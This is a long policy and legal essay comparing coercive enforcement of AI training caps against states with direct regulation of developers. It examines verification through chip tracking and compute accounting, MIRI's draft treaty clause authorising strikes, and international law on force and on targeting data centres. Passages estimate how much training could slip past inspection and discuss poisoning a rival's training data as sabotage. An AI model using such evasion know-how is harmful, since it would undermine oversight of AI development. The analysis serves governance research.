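# Enforcing International AI Agreements Against States by Coercion, Compared with Regulating AI Developers Directly

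## Two ways of enforcing a limit on AI training

A limit on AI training forbids anyone to train an AI model above a stated size, either entirely or without permission. Supporters fear that the most capable future systems will escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build. Governments could enforce the limit in two ways. Under coercive enforcement, they would agree to it by treaty and put pressure on any state that broke the agreement, using measures from sanctions up to military force. Under direct regulation, each government would place legal duties on the developers within its jurisdiction, with penalties for firms or their officers. The strictest form of direct regulation is licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model.

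As of early December 2026, no treaty cap (a limit on training that states accept by international agreement) is in force. The United States and China have got as far as an alert channel for serious AI incidents and a plan to compare testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also describes an understanding between them that humans take part in major military decisions.

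### An undeclared training run

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a large building in another country, with heavy cooling equipment and a new power line. An informant says it holds 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work, which have been training a single model for weeks. The host government has never declared the site.

One way to enforce a limit is through a rule that binds states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the procedure in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a government that found a suspected site would take its evidence to a Coalition Technical Body, the signatories' shared inspectorate, and ask for a challenge inspection,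 a neutral examination at short notice. The accused state would have five days to answer an inquiry. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, could then confirm a violation. It could order closer monitoring, require the state to give up the chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against a project to build superintelligence.

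The Council approves inspections by unanimous consensus, and MIRI describes no exception for cases in which the United States or China is the accused. Either state could apparently veto an inspection of itself, which makes inspections of little use against the two states that matter most. For them, the draft seems to depend on their own intelligence services, which it commits both to using, and on what each could do to the other.

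If the rule binds developers instead, the government that found the site has no legal power over it. It can give its evidence to the host country's regulator, which can act against the company using whatever powers its own legislature has granted. In the European Union, that regulator would be the European Commission, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes is the sole enforcer of the bloc's rules on AI models. This works if the host government wants its law obeyed. If that government owns the site or is protecting the firm, the regulator will do nothing, and the foreign government will again have to deal with a state.

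### Why the limit falls on computing power

Both kinds of rule need something to measure, and most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and 40 per cent of peak is a reasonable assumption for a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would make the model in the hidden building one of the larger ones of its time, since MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, starting with GPT-4. It would also be about 30 times the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴.

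Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps through international approval of each developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They judge that the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so they fall back on limiting compute, the number of operations used in training, as a proxy. The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits increasingly dangerous models over time. Some gains also come from work done after the main training run. Compute is useful as a proxy because it requires hardware, which is much harder to copy than software. Most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch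 firm ASML makes.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing does what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared computing.

Undeclared sites of the size in the example are hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, which the full MIRI text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), compares to the power use of an average American home. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that figure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of the chips would need about 130 megawatts, so the hidden building, with a tenth as many, would need about 13. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey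 of verification methods, concludes that sites with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. It also cites an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to check one by one, though the estimate leaves out data centres that are not identified as such.

Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls, and the MIRI draft covers clusters of chips down to about 16 H100s, which would draw around 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. A treaty with such a low threshold has to track chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart recommend this in any case, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Working from public sources, the research institute Epoch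 AI could place only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a particular facility, and could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. That leaves 4.5 million chips without a known owner, or 450 times the contents of the hidden building. Governments presumably know more than Epoch does, but a treaty would require them to be able to demonstrate it to one another.

Once inside, inspectors still have to find out what the chips have been used for. One method is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, the inspectors re-run a sample to check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. How well this works depends heavily on the cap. In 90 days, 10,000 chips supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify the use of 95 per cent of them, the remainder is still enough for about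 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below the scale of the largest models, so the method could enforce a cap of 10²⁵ operations but not one of 10²⁴.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record power use and the like, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but those that rely on hardware will probably remain open to cheating until much more research is done. For the near future, verification therefore means having inspectors count chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart say could begin at once wherever the host lets them in. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a more drastic proposal,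 made in October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers, that would leave less to verify. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones.

### The two ladders

Detecting a violation does not stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, cannot force anyone to comply. It reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and they decide what to do. Governments would also have to enforce a limit on AI training, and they could choose from responses of increasing severity.

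Enforcement against a state starts with diplomatic pressure, which can escalate from private questions to a demand for inspection, a public accusation and an appeal to the Security Council. Sanctions come next, including trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. Export controls are narrower and better targeted at AI, since a country that cannot make advanced chips has to buy them. The United States already uses them against China without a treaty. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also covering chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

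All of these measures are slow. Export controls block future shipments but don't affect chips already delivered, and the training run in the example will be over in a few months. A government determined to stop that run will find little among these measures that acts in time. The next more severe option is sabotage, which could range from corrupting software to wrecking a power supply, followed by armed force. Forcible enforcement means armed force or sabotage that does comparable damage.

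The fear about forcible enforcement is escalation, meaning that a conflict becomes more violent or spreads to more places, targets or states. A conflict has escalated if a strike on the data centre leads to a missile attack on an air base, or draws in an ally. Trade retaliation is milder. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rules. That retaliation involved no violence, though a dispute that begins this way could still turn violent.

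A regulator's first step against a firm is an information order, which obliges the developer to hand over records of its chips, training runs and test results. If the developer refuses or breaks a rule, the regulator fines it. The regulator can then suspend an activity by halting a training run or taking a model off the market. If developers need a licence, it can withdraw that too. Prosecutors can charge company officers who lied or defied the regulator's orders.

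In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made the developer Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, using export controls rather than a law on AI (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days in which government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide. The order covered access to finished models, not training, but it shows how fast a government can act against a firm in its own territory. It also shows that export controls can be used to regulate developers directly as well as to coerce states.

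The last step in enforcing a limit against either a state or a developer is force, if arresting an executive counts as force. But a developer has no army and no allies with armies. It can sue, lobby or move abroad. Moving abroad is the most serious problem for a limit on training, because the developer then becomes the responsibility of another government, which may not have such a limit.

### Enforcement, attack and policing

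A missile strike on an AI training site is a different act depending on whether the host state had agreed to a limit on training. If the state accepted a treaty cap and then broke it, the strike enforces a rule the state agreed to, after an inspection and a hearing it also agreed to, and within any limits on force the treaty sets. Without a treaty, the strike is an attack on a rival's AI project. It would usually be preventive, meant to stop a danger that may arise later, rather than pre-emptive, meant to stop an imminent one. The attacker alone decides what counts as evidence, how much is enough and when to stop. If the host country's own police shut the site down instead, no state has coerced another, and there is no war between states.

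The MIRI draft treaty authorises its members to act against any "state or actor" trying to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. Such a state has broken no promise, so an attack under the treaty looks to it much like an attack without one.

That difference matters for legitimacy, which can rest on consent, legality, fairness, accountability and results. These are the grounds on which those bound by a rule accept it as rightful. A signatory that cheats has at least consented to the rule. An outsider has not, so the enforcing states would have to rely on results and persuade it that a catastrophe would have happened without enforcement. Fairness is already contentious. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI standards. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*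 points out that neither the United States nor China signed. A council of only those two would have trouble persuading other countries that it was fair.

Direct regulation is not automatically legitimate either. Informal negotiations ended the June restrictions within weeks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary administrative rule.

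### When the government itself refuses

A treaty limiting AI training still relies on direct regulation, because the treaty binds governments, while companies answer to domestic law. The treaty's cap does not reach a company until its government passes a law to apply it or finds an existing one that fits. The drafts and proposals all provide for this. The MIRI text directs each signatory to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce its restrictions on AI research. The first commitment in "Chips for Peace", a framework for the United States and its allies published in Lawfare, is that states regulate their own frontier developers.

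Domestic law can also be the harder part. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such restrictions would fare under the US Constitution. It concludes that a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which is the kind of restriction American courts are most reluctant to allow. An American president could therefore sign a treaty in good faith and then see courts strike down parts of it.

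Where a government is willing to enforce a limit, a firm on its territory faces much the same regulator, limit and penalty under either approach. The approaches differ when a government refuses, whether because it runs the project itself, protects the firm that does, or never accepted a limit. Direct regulation then offers no further remedy, and other states must either tolerate the training run or begin escalating coercion against that state. A treaty adds agreed inspections, a procedure, and some prior consent to coercion, but it doesn't give strong states any means of coercion they lack today.

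How often that situation would arise is debatable. Scher and Thiergart accept that the US could govern frontier development through domestic regulation alone, at least in the short term, if strong chip controls and very good security around American models preserved its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put international coordination first in an earlier plan, but in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) they say it may be good to start at home and expand from there. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American work. The argument is much weaker for a state that can make its own chips and find its own algorithms, and coercing such a state would also be the most dangerous.

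## What draft treaties authorise and what the law on force allows

The best-known call to enforce a limit on AI training by military force is a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He was responding to a March 2023 open letter that proposed a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Yudkowsky argued that six months was nowhere near enough and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to make large training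 runs less likely.

Some readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He did accept a risk of nuclear retaliation, since he thought the allies should destroy the site even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to hit back. Whether taking that risk is rational depends on how states respond to such threats. He wanted the allies to announce their intention well in advance, because a government that expected them to back down might build the site and cause a war it didn't intend.

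He also rejected the charge that he was advocating violence. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. But he conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to bomb a state outside it would be extraordinary. The nearest precedent he offered was Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A reader replying to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post about the article, objected that the strike was neither lawful nor authorised by any treaty. The UN Security Council did condemn it at the time.

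Yudkowsky defends the airstrike as acceptable because it is lawful, but he concedes that the treaty does not bind the country being bombed. Something other than the treaty would therefore have to make the strike lawful. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* restates his position as applying when "a country outside of the agreement was in violation", which has the same problem, because a state can't violate an agreement it never joined.

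### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have members ban all training above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead only if the government reports it beforehand, opens the code and data to the shared inspectorate, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model, including any that predates the agreement, would have a lower limit of 10²³. Without that rule, a developer could add another 10²⁴ operations to a model already trained with far more.

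Members also have to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, so a cheat who stays within the chip limit could carry out a training run that should have had approval. Reaching the forbidden scale of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years, which is too long to be useful.

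These limits are low by current standards. By MIRI's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI set the limits cautiously because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Given these improvements, the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

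The low cap matters more because breaking it could lead to more than a fine. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under the draft, a company that trained a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 without permission would be assumed to be trying to build such an AI.

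The draft's timetable is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with how quickly a large cluster can exceed the training cap. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, answer it within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council ordering an inspection. MIRI hopes this is quick enough for members to wait for a ruling before they act on their own. The undeclared building with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so a cap this low gives almost no warning before a breach. The breach would not in itself be an emergency, since the resulting model would be no larger than many that people already use.

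### Article XII, clause by clause

The power to use force is in Article XII, which exists in two versions. One is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The draft's writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. The other version is in Appendix A of MIRI's November report. Quotations from the article below follow the online wording, which the website also gives on a separate page, *Article XII*.

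The justification in the opening paragraph is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every member, that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because the threat is so large and fast.

Article XII lets any single member take protective actions if it has "credible evidence" that a government or private group is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules on training, chips or research, or "imminently intends" to. The target's country need not have joined the treaty. The draft doesn't define credible evidence or require anyone to confirm it first. The Executive Council can recommend protective actions after a hearing, but a member can act without a recommendation. The word "imminently" doesn't limit the clause much, because it describes how soon the forbidden activity will start, and the harm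 could still be years away.

Protective actions "should be used as a last-resort", after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large site can break the cap in three days, so a government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive. Even in slower cases, a member must appeal to the Security Council but may proceed if the appeal fails.

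The draft permits cyber sabotage, the "interdiction or seizure" of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disablement of facilities that directly support the work. All are directed at equipment and buildings, and the draft does not name researchers as targets. However, the list begins with "such as", so it is not complete.

Members acting under the clause must keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They may not use the clause as a pretext for regime change, taking resources or annexing territory. They may not occupy territory permanently, though temporary occupation is apparently allowed. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It can publish this at the start or "as soon as security permits", so a covert operation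 could stay covert for a while.

The action must end once the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target has verifiably given up or lost the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other members "shall not regard measured Protective Actions" as provocative, and they give up the right to respond with reprisals or sanctions. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it wasn't, the Council can impose the ordinary penalties on the attacker, including sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. The draft does not provide for compensating a state that another member wrongly bombed.

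Appendix A repeats nearly all of this but sets up different institutions. In the online version, a Council of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states decides by majority. It also reports each review to a conference in which every member has a vote. In Appendix A, the United States and China decide by consensus, and there is no wider conference. A majority could therefore condemn an American or Chinese strike under the online text, while under Appendix A the attacker could apparently block the finding. Appendix A also replaces "shall" in Article XII with the present tense, so members "do not regard" protective actions as provocative. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a binding duty, and other articles in Appendix A keep the word, so a member that objected to a protective action could argue that this wording is not binding.

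MIRI acknowledges that similar agreements usually leave the use of force unstated. It included the clause because it considers deterrence central to the agreement and thinks written conditions might make abuse harder. The second reason has some merit, since a state that publishes its aims and stopping conditions is easier to hold to them, even if the legal basis of its attack is doubtful.

### Withdrawal and lost benefits instead of force

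Most arms-control treaties let a state leave when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. MIRI's draft does too, with 12 months' notice, but a state gains little by leaving because it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. MIRI acknowledges that these terms go beyond any it readily found in earlier treaties.

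Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a more pessimistic case, in which China and the NATO countries agree to cap training compute but none of them can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then have only minor material reasons to comply, and cheating would mainly damage their reputations. Since nobody could make a great power stay, Finke looks for terms under which it would rarely want to leave. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. The cap would then rise as those conditions were met, and a member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

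Finke proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, compared with MIRI's 12. He bases this on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a site for them, and members need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a rival might finish its site and train several models before a member bound by a 12-month notice period could leave. But a short notice period leaves inspectors little time to deal with the departing state's chips. Finke's figure is fairly short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

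States might still be able to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard code on treaties, generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that doesn't mention it. But Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, under strict conditions. Finke thinks a likely example would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He leaves open how the other members should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate. MIRI's draft provides for force in that situation.

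Some designs would penalise departure by means other than an attack. The online draft allows only members to own large AI clusters, so a state that stays out loses access to the hardware. The "Chips for Peace" framework shares benefits among members and controls exports to other states. MIRI also mentions three stronger options that it did not adopt. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the main sites could sit in third countries that would confiscate them if their owner broke the rules.

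A state that accepts a kill switch has agreed to a specific device with a specific function, and another state can use it without entering anyone's territory. A kill switch is much easier to defend in law than a general permission to bomb. However, none of these designs works against a state that makes its own chips and never joined the agreement.

Unlike Article XII, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) would bind states more tightly against war. Carayannis and Draper think superintelligence is most dangerous if it appears while states still consider war normal. In their view, a treaty that widened the permission to use force would make that problem worse.

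### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" between states. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen's *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024) lists only three exceptions: the affected state's consent, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

The ban on threats could make it illegal to deter violations by announcing strikes in advance. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a state's declared readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. If the strikes in Article XII are illegal, so is the public warning that Yudkowsky considers essential, and the legal problem arises as soon as states adopt the clause, before any strike.

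Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over those in any other agreement, so states can't escape Article 2(4) by signing a treaty that contradicts it. Article XII therefore has to fit one of the three exceptions, and how it fits them depends on whether the target state signed the treaty.

### Striking a state that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The ICJ applied the same idea to weapons in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), when it found that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't break it. Likewise, a state that never accepted an AI treaty's cap on training compute doesn't break the treaty by exceeding the cap, and the members' agreement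 to permit a strike on that state doesn't change its legal right not to be attacked.

The Security Council could change this. It can declare a situation a threat to peace and then authorise force against any state, whatever treaties that state has signed. It can also impose general duties on all states, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep terrorists and other private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A resolution requiring all states to observe a training cap would largely solve the problem of states that don't join the treaty.

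Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A permanent member can veto enforcement measures even when it is the state accused. If the United States and China both wanted the treaty, the Council might well act against a small state without powerful allies. It would not authorise force against a permanent member, or against a state that one of them was determined to protect.

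Without the Security Council's authorisation, the attacker has to rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and require the victim to wait until it is attacked. Many others accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, and they usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a test that lawyers still use.

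*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, distinguishes anticipatory self-defence, which corresponds to a pre-emptive attack and requires near certainty that an attack is coming and about when, where and by whom, from preventive self-defence, which does not require that certainty. A strike on an ordinary training run is preventive on this definition, even though Article XII calls it "pre-emptive", because nobody could say whether the model would cause harm, or when, where and at whose direction. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering AI in general, not superintelligence, but their conclusion shows how hard it would be to justify such a strike as a response to an imminent attack.

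A defender of Article XII could reply that the *Caroline* test was meant for dangers a government can see approaching, and that its purpose was to stop states from attacking while they had other means of protection. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance for self-defence would come during training, and a rule that made states wait would deny them that right when their survival depended on it. Some lawyers already read imminence flexibly. A formula in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, requires only "a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack is imminent". The ICJ, in its 1996 opinion, declined to rule out the use of nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence where a state's survival was at stake. The law on force also changes with what states do and accept as law. If nearly all of them signed a treaty that described superintelligence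 as a threat to everyone's survival, that would be evidence that the meaning of imminence had shifted.

The difficulty with this argument is that self-defence requires an attack. A company that trains a dangerous model is reckless, but it isn't attacking anybody, and neither is the government that lets it. If the model later escaped and killed people, that would be an enormous accident. The flexible reading of imminence developed largely in response to terrorists, who intend to strike but keep the date and place secret. It requires less evidence of when and where an attack will happen, but still assumes that somebody intends to attack. The ICJ's remark about survival also concerned states already acting in self-defence.

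The cap further weakens the case for self-defence. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI limit, by 2025 without causing a global catastrophe, so a run slightly above 10²⁴ can't be evidence of an imminent attack. The draft presumes that the developer of such a run is aiming at superintelligence, but a state outside the treaty never agreed to that presumption. The argument from self-defence would be much stronger with evidence about the particular system, such as tests showing that it was already breaking out of its developer's control, or orders to use it as a weapon, but Article XII doesn't require either.

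Against states outside the treaty, the clause appears to authorise nothing that the law didn't already permit, and a strike based only on a breach of the cap would very probably be illegal. An unlawful bombing is itself an armed attack, so the target could lawfully defend itself by force and ask its allies to help. The ban on reprisals would not bind the target or any ally outside the treaty.

### Striking a state that signed

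A signatory is in a different position because consent can make force lawful. Governments regularly invite foreign troops onto their territory, and this is not considered an invasion. A defender of Article XII could argue that signatories consented in advance when they accepted the cap, the conditions for force and the duty not to treat a strike as aggression. On this reading, a strike on a signatory would not conflict with Article 2(4), because the Charter does not forbid force to which the affected state has agreed, and Article 103 would have nothing to override.

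States have signed such clauses before. The founding treaty of the African Union, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembly of all the members decides to. A closer parallel to Article XII is the 1960 treaty under which Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of Cyprus. If joint action proved impossible, each could act alone, but only to restore the constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the clause covered armed force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. Article XII is clearer about force, but it too lets one state act alone for a stated purpose and leaves it to that state to withdraw.

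The argument against advance consent is that the ban on force is more than an ordinary treaty obligation. Most lawyers regard at least its core, the ban on aggression, as a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states can't contract out of. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. On this view, states can agree to a particular foreign operation, but they can't give others a standing licence to attack them. Consent also has to exist when the force is used. A government that orders its air defences to fire on the incoming planes no longer consents, and it's doubtful that its signature on a treaty years earlier still counts as consent.

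The draft makes this harder by being vague about what a signatory has agreed to. The head of the inspectorate can change the training threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval. A member could therefore face force for exceeding a threshold set after its parliament ratified the treaty. Any member may also judge the evidence for itself, so a signatory has in effect consented to being attacked even if the evidence convinces only one other member.

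Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether force against a treaty party would be legal, but the case for legality is clearly stronger than it is for force against states outside the treaty. A redraft could strengthen it further by requiring a vote before any strike, listing the sites covered, and fixing the threshold that would justify force. These changes would slow any strike, and the United States and China could each veto a strike on itself.

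A member that has withdrawn is somewhere between these cases. The Vienna Convention releases a departing state from future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, as MIRI's draft does, so the coalition could claim that the original consent survives. MIRI cites as a precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, even though North Korea had announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council has the authority to impose sanctions on any state, so this precedent doesn't show that former treaty partners may bomb a state that has left.

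### Sanctions and sabotage

If a signatory breaks the cap, the other members can respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but that the law allows in response to another state's wrong. They could suspend a trade agreement or freeze government assets, provided the response is proportionate and aims to get the offender to comply. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the usual reference, rule out force as a countermeasure, however serious the breach. A state that never joined the treaty hasn't breached it, so members can use only measures that are lawful anyway, such as refusing visas and, within the limits of trade law, refusing to sell chips.

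Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, assume that the law on force applies whatever means a state uses. Code that burned out a data centre's power supply would therefore be judged by the same test as a missile that did so. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has formally claimed this.

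Quieter methods may fall below the threshold for force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, the corruption of the data on which a model trains, is unlikely to amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention if it is coercive and interferes with matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. They judge this case by case, according to what the saboteur is trying to achieve. An operation intended to force a government to give up its AI programme looks more like coercion than one that only makes a model worse. Even so, the Lieber Institute article concludes that carefully designed sabotage could slow a rival's AI work without breaking international law.

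Article XII groups all these measures together and makes them subject to the same condition, but the law would treat them differently. A member might need no treaty to justify poisoning a training run, whereas the treaty alone could not justify bombing the building. The draft would be easier to defend if it had one clause allowing any member to carry out operations below the level of force and another requiring Security Council authorisation for armed attack.

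### When a data centre is a lawful target

A state with a good reason to use force must still choose lawful targets. Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies equally to both sides, whichever was justified in going to war. On the usual view, a single airstrike by one state on another is enough for it to apply.

On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind. No public information shows whether the centres were directly supporting military operations.

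That gap matters because a data centre is a lawful target only if it is a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) adds that an attacker must treat a site as civilian unless it can establish that the site makes such a contribution or is intended to. A site that hosts military work can therefore qualify as a target even if most of its customers are civilians. ICT4Peace expects many disputed cases as AI and cloud companies take on more defence work.

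An AI training site fits this test badly. A private laboratory training a general model for sale contributes nothing to military action, and preventing a future catastrophe is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense, even if it matters far more. The attacker could rely to some extent on the word "purpose", which covers intended future use. A government laboratory building a model to run cyber attacks would probably qualify, but mere carelessness, which MIRI fears most, would probably not make a company's site qualify.

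Developers usually keep copies of their models and could resume training elsewhere after a strike, so a state that wants the training to stop might have to hit several sites. Each site would have to pass the same legal test. In UNIDIR's view, backup arrangements do not count in judging the military advantage of destroying a particular facility.

If a site qualifies, the attacker must still take precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For data centres, most of that harm may occur far from the building. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites an accidental fire in Strasbourg in 2021 that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Some banks in the United Arab Emirates also reported outages after the March strikes. According to ICT4Peace, the more civilians depend on a site, the more seriously the attacker has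 to consider other means. Striking an isolated building used only to train a secret model would cause fewer of these problems than striking a commercial cloud site where the training run shares power and cooling with servers that hold hospital records.

The draft treaty limits civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas humanitarian law prohibits excessive harm even if the mission then has to be abandoned. The treaty's members could not replace the humanitarian rule with a looser one by agreement. Humanitarian law also protects the engineers inside a data centre, who as civilians may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR leaves open whether running a data centre that serves both civilian and military customers could ever count as taking a direct part. It is hard to see how training a commercial model in peacetime could.

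## What theory predicts about escalation

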